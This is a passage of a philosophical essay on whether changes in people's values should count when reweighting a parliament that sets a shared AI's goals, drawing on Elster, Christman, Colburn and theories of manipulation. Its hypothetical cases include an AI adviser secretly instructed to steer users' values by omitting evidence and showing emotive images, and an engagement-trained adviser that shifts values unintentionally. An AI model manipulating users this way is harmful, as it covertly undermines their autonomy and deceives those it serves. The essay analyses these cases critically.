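People acquire their first values before they can assess them. In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr (2018) uses this fact and a story by Greg Egan to defend Frankfurt. Egan's narrator, Mark, has brain damage that leaves him unable to enjoy anything. Doctors give him an artificial neural network built from records of four thousand dead men, and he adjusts his tastes with software. When he falls in love, he worries that the choice isn't really his. Later he decides that inheriting from four thousand more people makes little difference, since everyone has to make a life out of what they inherit. Cyr argues that nobody controls the character they start with, so if acting from a character one didn't control ruled out freedom, no child could grow into a free person. Cyr concludes that this lack of control cannot be what makes a manipulated adult unfree.

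The argument succeeds against anyone who requires control all the way back. Mele's latest condition doesn't require this, because it applies only when bypassing overturns long-standing values for which the person was responsible. It therefore covers Paul, who had such values and lost them, but not a baby, who has none yet. The drawback is that it also doesn't cover someone whom a manipulator shaped from birth.

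Christman's 1991 account has more trouble with values acquired in childhood. A four-year-old cannot attend to the development of her values in the required way, and it is hard to say what she would have done with powers of reflection she did not have. If immaturity counts as something that inhibits reflection, nearly all first values fail the test. The 2009 account avoids this by letting the adult judge. She can look back at a childhood she had no say in and accept the values she formed there, unless her education was so restrictive that it distorts her judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* add that acceptance does not count under conditions that effectively prevent reflection, and question whether victims of oppression typically escape such conditions.

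The question of first values doesn't come up in the hundred principals' review, which covers changes since the founding. It would come up if the principals' children grew up with an AI tutor and took seats at eighteen. The children would have no earlier values to return to, but the parliament could still explain how the tutor had chosen their lessons and ask whether they wanted to disown what they had learned to care about.

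### Control while the change is happening

AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann has proposed a historical criterion with AI in mind. Ammann holds that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how far the person determined it herself and whether she remained able to slow, stop or redirect it. Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea.

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually hears what his friend hears in the music. He could have given up at any point. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls reasons like Daniel's "proleptic", meaning they rest on a value the person can so far only partly grasp. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. She may have freely chosen to attend her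 first meetings, but the cult's methods undermined her ability to steer what followed. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts serving videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed with it.

Ammann counts Daniel's change as largely legitimate, Elsa's as largely illegitimate, and Finley's as somewhere in between. Finley did not set out to change, the company's revenue shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, but nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa. Christman's non-alienation test might give a more definite answer. If Finley learned how the recommender worked, was not bothered by it, and kept listening to jazz, the love of jazz would count as Finley's own.

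A practical advantage of Ammann's criterion is that an investigator can check much of it without guessing how anyone would feel in a hypothetical situation. The investigator can find out whether users could switch the recommendations off and whether they knew where the system was leading them. Group 1's members could end their conversations and knew what the AI was for. Group 2's members could also stop talking, but they did not know the conversations were leading them in a particular direction, so they could not correct it. Group 3's members could not reopen their projects, although they could notice what was happening to their interests.

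Legitimacy probably depends on more than control. A man who comes to love a child he never planned for has little control over the change, but few people would call it illegitimate. Some worthwhile changes also can't be interrupted safely. Ammann takes that objection seriously and presents the criterion as a starting point that still has to be tested on parenting and education.

### Christman's two tests and the twenty principals

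Group 1 passes both of Christman's tests easily. Its eight members knew that the AI was trying to inform their choice, heard both sides and did not resist. They would learn little from a fuller history, so they have little reason to feel alienated by it.

The tests can still give different results for a member of Group 1. Suppose her concern for nature has become an obsession that she repudiates and cannot shake off. Like Alice's craving, the obsession is still autonomous on the 1991 account because she accepted its development, but on the 2009 account it is no longer her own.

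Group 2 did not resist, but its members could not attend to the real process because they did not know about the instructions. Under the 1991 conditions, whether their changes count depends on what they would have done had they known. Most people who found out that someone was using a trusted adviser to influence them would probably end the conversation, or at least start arguing back. If so, their changes fail those conditions. Under Christman's 2009 conditions, a member's value would pass if she were in the same position as the pianist. She might be furious with whoever gave the instructions and yet, after hearing the evidence the adviser left out, find that she loves the river and wants to go on loving it.

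The same division appears in Group 3. A principal who had hoped for years to build a factory would probably have resisted if she had watched her interest fade because the planning system had closed the option, so the change fails Christman's 1991 test. Today she may be relieved to have lost the ambition and see no reason to want it back, which would satisfy the non-alienation test. But Christman requires her acceptance to hold in a variety of conditions, and it would not if she felt robbed as soon as she imagined the factory becoming possible again.

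These differences could decide who controls the AI. Under the 1991 account, if all twelve members of Groups 2 and 3 would have resisted, only Group 1's eight seats move and growth keeps its majority. Under the 2009 account, conservation wins 51 to 49 if all of Group 1's seats move and three of the twelve would accept their new value after learning how they acquired it.

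## The adaptive-preference view: values that shrink to fit the options

An AI-run planning system closed off the projects that the six principals in Group 3 wanted, and some time later they stopped wanting them. Nobody had tried to change their minds. The standard term for this kind of change, from the social theorist Jon Elster, is "adaptive preference", a preference that shifts, without the person's awareness, to fit the options she has.

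### The fox and the grapes

Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from this fox, since he doesn't want them. Elster replies that the fox thinks them sour only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his preference can't justify excluding him.

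Elster's objection extends beyond utilitarianism. He asks why people's wants should guide social choice at all when they may come from "a process that preempts the choice". *The Market and the Forum* (Elster, 1986) makes the same objection to theories of voting that take people's preferences as given and look only for a fair way to combine them. The objection also applies to a moral parliament that reallocates seats whenever their holders change their minds.

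Wanting many things one can't have is frustrating, and the mind can relieve the frustration by wanting less. Elster says this happens "behind my back", through something more like a drive than a decision. The adjustment also tends to go too far, leaving people content with less than they could have.

In the preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), Richard Holton points out that the fable of the fox and the grapes is slightly misleading, because the fox makes a factual mistake about the grapes. Elster would still have objected if the fox had stopped wanting them without any false belief. Holton adds that if wants adapted to everything, every policy would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying people's wants would give no guidance on which to choose.

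### What adaptation is not

Several other changes look much like adaptive preferences from outside. Suppose a woman misses a promotion she had hoped for. She may tell herself that her bosses fear her talent, which is wishful thinking, because it distorts her view of the situation. If she concludes that the top job was never worth having, her preference has adapted. Or she may notice that she is frustrated, understand why, and deliberately learn to enjoy the free time her present job leaves her. Elster calls this response character planning and thinks it can leave a person better off without making her less autonomous.

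Character planning usually makes the available option look better, while adaptation makes the lost one look worse. A man in a disappointing marriage can learn to appreciate his wife's good points, or he can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down. Elster treats this contrast as a tendency, and says that in general one can tell which process was at work only from the actual history of the want.

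Learning can be hard to distinguish from adaptation. A farm worker who dreads the city moves there and comes to prefer it. He may have discovered what city life is like, or he may have resigned himself to it. Elster suggests imagining him back on the farm. If he learned something, returning alone should not undo his new preference, but if he merely adapted, he would come to prefer the farm again.

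In precommitment, people shape their options to fit what they already want. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Others refuse to marry because they want to be sure their love isn't an adaptation to having no way out.

Elster also separates adaptation from manipulation. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but he doubts that rulers can usually bring this about on purpose. The subjects adapt because constant frustration would be unbearable. Likewise, the supporters of conservation may have benefited when Group 3 lost interest in growth, but that is no evidence that any of them planned it. If someone had closed the projects to change the six principals' values, the case would involve manipulation as well.

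### Elster's two checks

The farm worker's imagined return applies one of Elster's two main checks, restoring the old situation to see whether the old preference comes back. Elster notes that addiction can also be hard to reverse, so a lasting change need not come from learning, and that a person can lose a preference she gained by learning.

The other check is whether the person was free to do otherwise. If she wants to do something, can do it, and knows she could also refrain, then necessity isn't shaping her want, though other disreputable influences might be. Elster adds a weaker sign for people who lack that freedom. Someone who wants many things she can't have probably doesn't habitually adjust her wants to her options, so there is less reason to suspect the wants she can satisfy.

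He also tentatively offers a formal condition. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options, and let x P₁ y and x P₂ y mean that a person strictly prefers x to y when she faces S₁ and S₂ respectively. Her preferences meet the condition if there is no pair for which x P₁ y and y P₂ x. A change in the available options may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it should not reverse a strict preference.

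In Elster's example, a free man would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, where he can no longer be a civilian, he comes to rank guard first, civilian second and prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between civilian and prisoner while still ranking both above guard, Elster would have credited him with "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

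Group 3 fails this condition because its members strictly preferred growth while their projects were possible and now strictly prefer conservation. They would have passed if they had become indifferent between the two.

### Happier before the factories

Elster's longest example is of the opposite change, in which people come to want more. He asks whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing if it raised people's wants faster than their ability to satisfy them.

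He compares pre-industrial life, industrial life, and a possible society in which more people share the benefits of industry. Invented scores can illustrate the comparison. Pre-industrial life scores 10 by the wants people had before industry, and both alternatives score less. Industry then gives people new wants. Industrial life scores 7 by these new wants, pre-industrial life scores 4, and the society with wider benefits scores 9. People would now hate to go back, because their score would drop from 7 to 4, even though they are less satisfied than they were before industry, when it was 10.

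A utilitarian who works only with rankings can't say which life is better, because people's old wants favor the old life and their new wants favor the industrial one. One who adds up amounts of satisfaction has to recommend the old life, which scores 10 to the industrial life's 7. Elster finds this unacceptable because people who had adapted to a narrow life have begun to want things for themselves, and he thinks this gain in autonomy can outweigh some loss of satisfaction. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who called the old rural existence cosy and romantic but "not worthy of human beings".

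Elster admits that the frustration might come from unrealistic hopes rather than higher wants, in which case a utilitarian could dismiss it as irrational. Hopes and wants feed each other, and he has no clear way to separate them.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, observes a further problem, which is that Elster's own signs of autonomy conflict in this example. People now want something better than anything available, which Elster counts as evidence that they are no longer adapting. But they have also reversed a strict preference between the old life and the industrial one, which his formal condition forbids. Mongin also doubts that people can always rank societies they have never seen, as the example requires the pre-industrial population to do.

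The formal condition is therefore better for flagging suspect value changes than for deciding whether they should count. It also seems reasonable to be more suspicious of a reversal when options have shrunk than when they have grown. The workers in Elster's example wanted more as their prospects improved, whereas Group 3 lost interest in growth after its projects became impossible.

### Colburn's repair

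Elster says he can't define an autonomous want. He can list ways in which wants go wrong, but he can't guarantee that the remaining wants are autonomous. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that this approach is circular because Elster must already know why adaptation is bad for autonomy to put it on the list, yet he hopes to learn what autonomy is from the list.

Colburn also doubts that Elster has successfully distinguished adaptation from character planning. Elster calls adaptation causal, but deliberate planning also has causes. He calls it unconscious, but so is the way most people come to want food or sleep. He says that a drive shapes adaptive preferences while higher-order desires guide character planning, but higher-order desires can also be adaptive. A wife may want to have only obedient desires because her society offers little to independent women.

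Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. Covert influence prevents a person from deciding for herself. An influence is covert when it explains her preference only as long as she is unaware of it. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while recognising that his only reason for believing it is that he can't reach them. (A persuader can work covertly too: Colburn's example is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film.)

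An influence is covert in Colburn's sense only if it depends on remaining hidden. A scientist who has never considered why she devotes her life to curing cancer can still be autonomous, because learning the explanation need not disturb her commitment. Character planning is never covert, since the person decides on it knowingly. A person could even ask an expert to change her preferences by hidden techniques, as long as she made that decision openly.

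This distinction would probably divide Group 3. One member might say, "They were never going to approve the factory, and I didn't want to spend ten years being angry about it." She knows why her values changed, and she still holds the new ones. Another might say that factories never did the town any good, a view she first expressed a month after the refusal. If she would have no reason to hold this view once she saw where it came from, the influence was covert.

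Learning how one's values adapted is likely to change what the parliament is trying to measure. Colburn notes of the cinema audience that once people learn what caused a desire, they either find independent reasons for it or disown it, and in both cases the old explanation no longer holds. If a member of Group 3 learns about her own adaptation and keeps her new value, she now holds it on a different basis, though her earlier change was still covert. Christman's test of non-alienation instead depends on whether she can accept the history once she knows it.

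### Is adaptation really the fault?

Everyone adapts their desires to their circumstances, and much of the time they are right to. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey (2010) defends giving up a desire because holding on to it makes one unhappy in one's actual situation. He calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. Unattainable desires bring disappointment and anxiety, and pursuing them takes time and effort that could go elsewhere. Breakey also thinks Elster distinguishes too sharply between blind adaptation and a philosopher's programme of self-discipline. A man who burns his old photographs after a separation and tells himself to get over it is shaping his own desires, though not very methodically.

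Breakey separates adaptive preference from several other responses to a lost option. Someone who is resigned still has the desire but has learned to treat it as pointless or unimportant. Someone else may suppress a desire through scorn, dwelling on the object's defects until it becomes available and she admits she wanted it all along. If a member of Group 3 is only resigned or only scornful, she may never have stopped valuing growth, and reweighting should leave her seat where it is because there is no change of value to judge.

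The philosopher Donald Bruckner goes further in defending adaptation. According to Breakey, he holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she didn't acquire it autonomously, provided she could retain it that way. This view is close to the endorsement account and also leaves open whether a value that is a person's own should gain weight in a shared target.

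Breakey accepts that adaptive preferences can be autonomous and can give their holder good reasons to act, but he advises caution about giving them certain roles in political processes. Elster offers a reason for this caution. Shoppers can reasonably expect others to respect their preferences as they are, to the extent that their choices affect only themselves. But citizens make choices for one another, so others may legitimately object when defective preferences decide the outcome.

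Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if typical adaptive preferences are a problem, it must be for some reason other than their being adaptive. For Group 3, this would mean asking whether the planning system closed the projects unfairly or left people badly informed, and treating the members' adjustment as a side issue.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) replies by building on work by the philosopher Luc Bovens. It accepts that only some adaptation is problematic and traces the problem to a specific error of reasoning. Suppose a driver with a long commute cares more about fuel economy than a handsome interior. When the economical car sells out, she has a reason to buy a different one but no reason to decide that fuel economy matters less, since her commute is as long as ever. Likewise, a principal may sensibly say she will work for the river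 because the factory is impossible. But if she now thinks jobs matter less, though the town needs them as much as before, she has let the loss of the factory option change a judgement it has no bearing on.

This gives an interviewer something definite to look for, and it answers Dorsey at least in part, because the error lies in how the person adapted. It is less useful when someone has lost interest and has no revised reasons to examine. Colburn, following the philosopher David Zimmerman, similarly objects that Bovens concentrates on the content of preferences and so overlooks important kinds of adaptation.

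Other critics focus on what people have adapted to. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. She later left and now helps other battered women report abuse to the police. Nussbaum objects to Vasanti's earlier acceptance of the abuse because it conflicts with objective human goods, including bodily integrity. The philosopher Serene Khader uses such a standard but also considers the bad conditions in which the preference formed. Khader also warns outsiders not to assume that oppressed women have come to think themselves inferior, since many compare themselves with their peers in ways that show a clear sense of their own worth.

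This approach has a great advantage for someone trying to help Vasanti, who can see that something is wrong without first reconstructing the exact psychological process behind Vasanti's acceptance of it. It is much less suited to a dispute between growth and conservation, because neither value resembles acceptance of abuse. The principals could still agree at the start on a short list of basic protections and refuse to give them up, even if someone seems content without them.

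### When an AI system controls the options

Elster's and Colburn's own examples include farm workers, soldiers, wives and cinema audiences. In the AI alignment literature, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name adaptation as one way preferences change. The applications below to planning systems, recommenders and automated services extend Elster's and Colburn's arguments and are not claims that either of them makes.

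A planning system is the clearest case. Every refusal removes an option, and people who receive enough refusals may stop wanting what they applied for. Elster suggests that when people rarely get ahead, they come to believe that nobody ever does, and adapt to that belief. A system that approves one factory proposal in twenty could have much the same effect on ambition as a ban. The recorded approval rate would leave out the applications that people no longer bothered to make.

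If the parliament then reweights the target to follow these shrunken ambitions, the effect can reinforce itself. The system refuses one side's projects, some people on that side adapt, the next review reduces the weight on their old value, and the system refuses more of their projects. This can happen without anyone intending it, and an operator who measures success by satisfaction may even mistake it for good service, because complaints fall as people stop asking.

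With recommenders, it matters what people believe about their options. A listener who has never heard of a kind of music differs from the fox because she is ignorant of it. But a listener who used to go to local concerts, and whose feed stops listing them, may conclude that there are none left and decide that live music was overrated, even though the concerts are still on and she is free to go. Elster's second check requires her to know that she is free, so tickets being on sale isn't enough for her to pass it.

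Automated services raise the same problem as the farm worker's case. Suppose a clinic replaces its nurses' visits with an automated check-in, and a year later most patients say they prefer it. Some will have discovered that they like answering questions late at night and not having to tidy the house for a visitor. Others may have stopped wanting company because they no longer expect it. Both groups would give the same answer in a survey, but the clinic could learn more by offering the visits again.

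AI can also widen people's options, for instance through translation or cheap tutoring. Elster's industrial example is a reason not to judge the resulting value changes by satisfaction. A woman who discovers at fifty that she could study engineering may become more frustrated than before. If she then wants more from a shared AI, her frustration is no reason to discount the change in her values.

### Reopening the factory

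The parliament can apply both of Elster's checks to Group 3 by reopening the options that the planning system closed. It would have to seriously consider the lost projects and make sure all six members knew. A sham offer would deceive them, and if they were only asked what they would want if factories were possible again, they could only guess. The parliament should also wait some months before asking which goal each member now supports, because an option may appeal to people briefly just because it was recently forbidden.

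If a member's interest in growth comes back, that is the reversal Elster associates with adaptation. Her seat continues to represent growth, even on the endorsement account, and no panel has to rule on her history. This is a considerable advantage, since Elster takes seriously the worry that people seeking power would take over any institution for filtering out bad preferences.

The same result can cast doubt on her original value. If her preferences follow whatever is available, she may have supported growth only because building was all her town offered. Elster saw that when people's preferences change with their situation in both directions, we can't use those preferences to judge which situation is better. Her return to growth is good evidence that the closure had been sustaining her support for conservation, but weaker evidence that growth was a value she had chosen for herself.

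Another member may know that she could have her factory and still prefer conservation. The closure then no longer sustains her value, which is a good reason to let her seat move. She may still have adapted to the closure at first and found better reasons later, and under Christman's 1991 conditions, that origin could count against the value. She may also be resigned, in Breakey's sense, so the parliament should ask whether she believes the offer is real and whether she thinks her wishes make any difference. If she answers no to either, her sticking with conservation is poor evidence that she values it.

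Some members may come back undecided. That would suggest the closure had partly shaped their earlier preference, and it would fit Elster's formal condition, which allows a preference to fade into indifference. A member might also come back wanting something neither side has proposed, such as a factory that pays to restore the marsh upstream. Elster would take this as a sign of release from adaptation, because what she wants most is not among the available options. Her seat would be hard to assign to either side, but there would be less reason to suspect that she wants only what she can get.

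The results could determine whether conservation has a majority. If Group 1's eight changes count and Group 2's six do not, conservation has 48 seats and needs three of Group 3's six changes to count.

Sometimes the parliament can't reopen the option because someone has sold the land or flooded the valley. It would then have to rely on the reasons the six give and on records of what each asked for before and after the closure. Elster considered using past preferences this way and thought they would be a crude guide at best, since someone who adapts to one loss may not adapt to the next.

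## The manipulation view: influence that goes around or misuses reason

Reopening the factory shows whether a value depended on the loss of an option. It can't help with Group 2, whose options never changed. Anyone who objects to what happened to Group 2 will probably object first to the secret instructions given to their adviser, and only then ask about the six people's state of mind. The manipulation view starts from this reaction and holds that a change of value should not count in a reweighting if someone produced it by manipulating the person whose value changed.

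Philosophers who write about free will often use "manipulation" for cases like Paul's, in which scientists rebuild much of a person's mind overnight. Ordinary manipulation is milder and far more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and won't use force. He might charm her, exaggerate the benefits of what he wants, make her feel guilty, do her a small favour so she feels obliged, teach her to doubt her own judgement, or sulk until she gives in. A good account should explain what these tactics have in common and how they differ from frank argument.

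The manipulation view need not settle whether such influence is always wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, prefers to define manipulation first and judge it afterwards, since manipulating a spouse into avoiding a serious health risk might be a good thing to do. That order suits reweighting, which also sets aside whether the new value is a good one.

### What "bypassing" could mean

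Mele used "bypassing" for influence that does not engage a person's capacity to weigh reasons. Many people describe manipulation this way too, but what the description covers varies widely with how literally they mean it.

Taken most literally, going around reason means that the target doesn't deliberate at all. The stock example is a subliminal "Drink Coke" message that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it, though real subliminal messages and hypnosis are almost certainly much weaker than their reputation. The philosopher Eric Cave adds influence that works on motives a person isn't conscious of having, without claiming that all manipulation is like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of Irving's tactics would count. Tonya thinks about the favour she owes, or the sulking she will have to put up with, and then decides. Group 2's members also deliberated,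 asking questions and weighing the replies over months of conversation. The literal reading implies that nobody manipulated them, which is a good reason to look for another reading.

A looser reading treats bypassing as hidden influence, because people can't reason about what they don't notice. Writing about technology in 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The political theorist Alan Ware had proposed a similar definition in 1981. As Noggle explains in *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), Ware's definition covers changes to a person's "tastes, lifestyle, values" as well as to single choices, which makes it especially relevant here. It requires that the target either doesn't know or doesn't understand how the manipulator is affecting her. Colburn's covert influence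 is similar but doesn't require an influencer.

Group 2's members read every message the adviser sent but didn't know what the messages were for. In cases like this, some philosophers look for a hidden intention rather than a hidden influence. According to Radim Belohrad, manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend. This account fits Group 2, whose members believed they were getting ordinary advice.

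The view that manipulation requires a hidden intention fits other cases badly. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and neither do friends who push someone to smoke. The target of a guilt trip often knows what the other person wants and gives in anyway. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, make a similar point about targeted advertising. People who notice it still complain that it is manipulative, which would be a conceptual mistake if manipulation had to be hidden. A defender of the view can reply that open guilt trips are really a kind of coercion, or that what matters is the attempt to hide the influence, even if it fails. Neither reply helps much with the teenager, who isn't threatening anyone or trying to hide anything.

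There is also hidden influence that few people would call manipulation. Suppose a mayor has benches put along the town's river, hoping that people who sit there will come to care about it, but never mentions this hope. If secrecy alone disqualified a value, a principal who came to love the river by sitting on one of those benches would lose her claim to a reweighting.

On the broadest reading, manipulation introduces something non-rational into a person's thinking. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preference, or adopts goals". Irving's tactics now count as manipulation, but so do many innocent ones. Vivid pictures of diseased lungs may put people off smoking without telling them anything new. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks a listener to imagine being on the receiving end and often relies on feeling more than on fact.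 Even someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to create an impression that one day's clothes can hardly justify.

This reading would fault Group 2's adviser for showing its users photographs of dead fish, and it would equally fault Group 1's AI for showing the same photographs after declaring its purpose. One could widen the idea of reason so that fitting emotions count as rational, but deciding which emotional appeals are fitting is close to the original question. Also, as Moti Gorin argues, a manipulator may use only good reasons.

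### Trickery

Noggle's own proposal, from 1996, defines manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of the standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, rather than as going around her reason. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice at hand. Deception is therefore only one kind of manipulation. Iago, for example, gives Othello a false belief about Desdemona, but then also works on his insecurity until his jealousy is out of all proportion.

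Claudia Mills offers a close variant in which the manipulator presents reasons she knows to be bad as if they were good. Anne Barnhill adds that the manipulated person typically falls short in ways that are not in her own interest. That addition seems a mistake for reweighting, because caring about conservation may not harm Group 2's members, and may even make them happier, while the supporters of growth lose six seats.

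The trickery account applies convincingly to Group 2 if the adviser's records show that it left out evidence or kept returning to minor grievances against developers. The members confided in it, which would have made such trickery easier. Jongepier and Klenk compare this personal knowledge to that of a gaslighter, who can make someone doubt her own judgement because he knows her weak points. They don't think personalisation is a fault in itself, since people like a record shop that knows their taste. But a tailored omission is harder to notice than a crude one, especially when each user sees only her own conversations.

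Defenders of the trickery account disagree about whose standards matter. Noggle and Mills use the influencer's. Suppose whoever instructed the adviser sincerely believed that nothing matters more than the river, and that six people who thought about little else would be seeing things in proportion. That person was trying to improve the six people's attention and emotions. On Noggle and Mills's view, a sincere fanatic could therefore use one-sided methods without manipulating anyone, provided the facts were true as far as the fanatic knew.

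Jason Hanna prefers objective standards, which would catch the fanatic. But someone must then decide how much attention a river deserves and how much grief over it is appropriate. A panel of growth supporters might find the grief excessive and infer that trickery produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint by the writer Sarah Skwire, who thought the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller were too ready to see manipulation wherever they disapproved of poorer consumers' choices. A parliament can reduce this danger by basing findings of manipulation on false statements and withheld facts, which are easier for political opponents to agree on than whether an emotion is misplaced.

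Even once its standards are settled, the trickery account misses tactics that most people recognise as manipulative. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife to eat the meal or he will hurt himself. If she believes him, her fear is appropriate and she has a good reason to eat. Klenk's other example is a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils will take more of it. The manager wants them to eat better and is not trying to give them a faulty belief or desire.

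### Pressure

The bad cook is easier to explain if manipulation can also be pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King developed this idea in their 1986 book on informed consent. In one of their cases, a doctor makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees because he feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Marcia Baron also treats some manipulation as pressure.

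Few of these writers think that all manipulation is pressure, and Faden, Beauchamp and King count deception as manipulative too. If all manipulation were pressure, Iago would not count as a manipulator, because he leaves Othello feeling that every step is his own idea. Some philosophers hold that either trickery or pressure is enough to make influence manipulative. That covers more cases but leaves it unclear why the two belong together, since lying and sulking influence people in such different ways.

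Pressure also explains changes in what people do better than changes in what they value. The patient takes the drug without coming to think that he should. Likewise, a principal whose AI companion turns cold whenever she defends growth may start telling the parliament that she supports conservation, just to avoid friction with the companion. She may still value growth as much as before. Years of such treatment could change that value too, since people often come to believe what they repeatedly say.

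Nothing in Group 2's history so far involves pressure. If the adviser's records contained no threats, displays of disappointment or appeals to loyalty, the adviser would not count as manipulative on this account, even though its instructions were secret. The case against the adviser would have to rest on trickery or the hidden intention.

### When nobody intends the change

Group 2 is an easy case for theories of manipulation because somebody gave the instructions. In a variation where nobody does, a company with no opinion about the river trains the adviser to keep people talking, scoring it on the length of each conversation. Users happen to spend twenty minutes on the river and eight on zoning, so training strengthens whatever leads the conversation to the river. A year later, six people who used to support growth care mostly about conservation.

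Jongepier and Klenk separate two requirements that such a case might fail. First, many philosophers think a manipulator must be an agent who can form intentions. If the adviser can't, it is at most a tool, and any manipulation must be the company's. Second, some philosophers also require a specific intention. On Noggle's view, for instance, the manipulator tries to make someone fall short of a standard. The company has intentions, but it doesn't seem to have this one.

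The more specific intention can easily be missing, as a real experiment shows. In 2012, as Sunstein recounts, Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer themselves, and the same happened with negative posts. The researchers deliberately tried to affect emotions to find out whether they could, but nothing suggests that they wanted anyone's sadness to be inappropriate. Many people were still alarmed, because a platform could use the same method to make its users sadder or angrier on purpose.

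Some philosophers think a person can manipulate others without consciously intending to. Baron thinks it is enough that she aims to get her way and is reckless about how she does it, even if she is unaware of the aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts work as an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. These proposals cover people who deceive themselves about their motives. It is less clear that they cover a system trained on a score, because it is disputed whether such a system has anything like Joan's motives. If a parliament had to settle that dispute before its review, the review might never happen.

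Ware's definition can be applied to a system without deciding whether the system is a moral agent, though Ware perhaps did not intend this. One of its conditions is that a moral agent in the influencer's position would normally be responsible for the results. For example, a human adviser who withheld other information to steer clients towards whatever kept them talking would be responsible for the effect on them. But the definition still depends on the target's ignorance, so it would not cover a system that influenced people by nagging.

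### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk argues that philosophers have focused too much on what manipulators intend and too little on what they fail to care about. A persuader wants listeners to change their minds because they see reasons to, whereas a manipulator uses whatever works. A manipulator may offer good reasons when they are effective, but would switch to flattery if it worked better. Klenk compares this indifference to what Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

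The exact proposal uses two conditional statements, and an influencer who fails either of them is manipulating:

- If a method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
- If the influencer had chosen a given method, that method would have revealed reasons to the target.

A method reveals reasons if it helps the target recognise reasons she has, and so makes her more likely to respond to them. Emotional methods can do this, so a frightening picture of a real danger may reveal reasons. Suppose Group 2's adviser, which was instructed to move a member, shows her a photograph of dead fish. The adviser would presumably have shown her the photograph even if it contained nothing relevant, provided it would still have moved her. A sincere teacher would in that case have looked for something relevant. The adviser therefore fails the first condition.

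The second condition is harder to interpret. Klenk adds it for an imagined case in which someone can influence the logical Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs, which always reveal reasons. Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate Spock. But a proof seems to meet the second condition as well, so it is not obvious how adding it helps. In practical cases, the first condition mostly determines what counts as manipulation.

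The account covers the bad cook, who wants the meal eaten by any means, and the cafeteria manager, who picks the layout for its effect. It also covers the adviser that a company trained on conversation length, since a score based on minutes alone rewards revealing reasons only when doing so prolongs the conversation. Applying the account doesn't require finding an intention in the adviser. An investigator can ask whether the adviser's methods would have changed if they had stopped helping users see reasons, and can test this by varying the messages and observing which ones the system selects. Klenk suggests that causal models could support such assessments but doesn't work one out.

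Training an AI on users' approval is a less clear-cut case. People often approve of an answer because it explains something well, and in those cases the training rewards good reasons. But people also approve of flattery. A system trained this way would probably give good reasons more reliably where users can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

It may seem odd to call a machine careless. Nobody accuses a thunderstorm of negligence when it frightens someone into loving her home town, because the storm could not have taken care. Jongepier and Klenk raise this problem themselves, asking whether a manipulator must be capable of care. One answer is to attribute the carelessness to the company, which could have chosen a better score. A parliament can also set blame aside, because it has to decide whether a process entitles a value to more weight. It can object that the process selected messages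 without regard to reasons. In this respect, carelessness closes the gap better for reweighting than for moral responsibility.

The drawback is that the account is very broad. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children, and that lovers may manipulate each other without doing anything wrong. A campaigner who gives excellent arguments for protecting rivers but cares only about winning office also counts as manipulative. If every value with a careless influence in its history were excluded, the values the campaigner's listeners formed would not count, even though the listeners had understood and accepted sound arguments. A finding of carelessness is therefore a good reason to examine what the influence did to the six people in the varied case. Discounting their values on that finding alone would penalize some of them for someone else's motives.

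The finding is more damaging in the original case because the adviser was meant to produce a particular value whatever the reasons, and its users could not have known to check.

### Why manipulation might void a value

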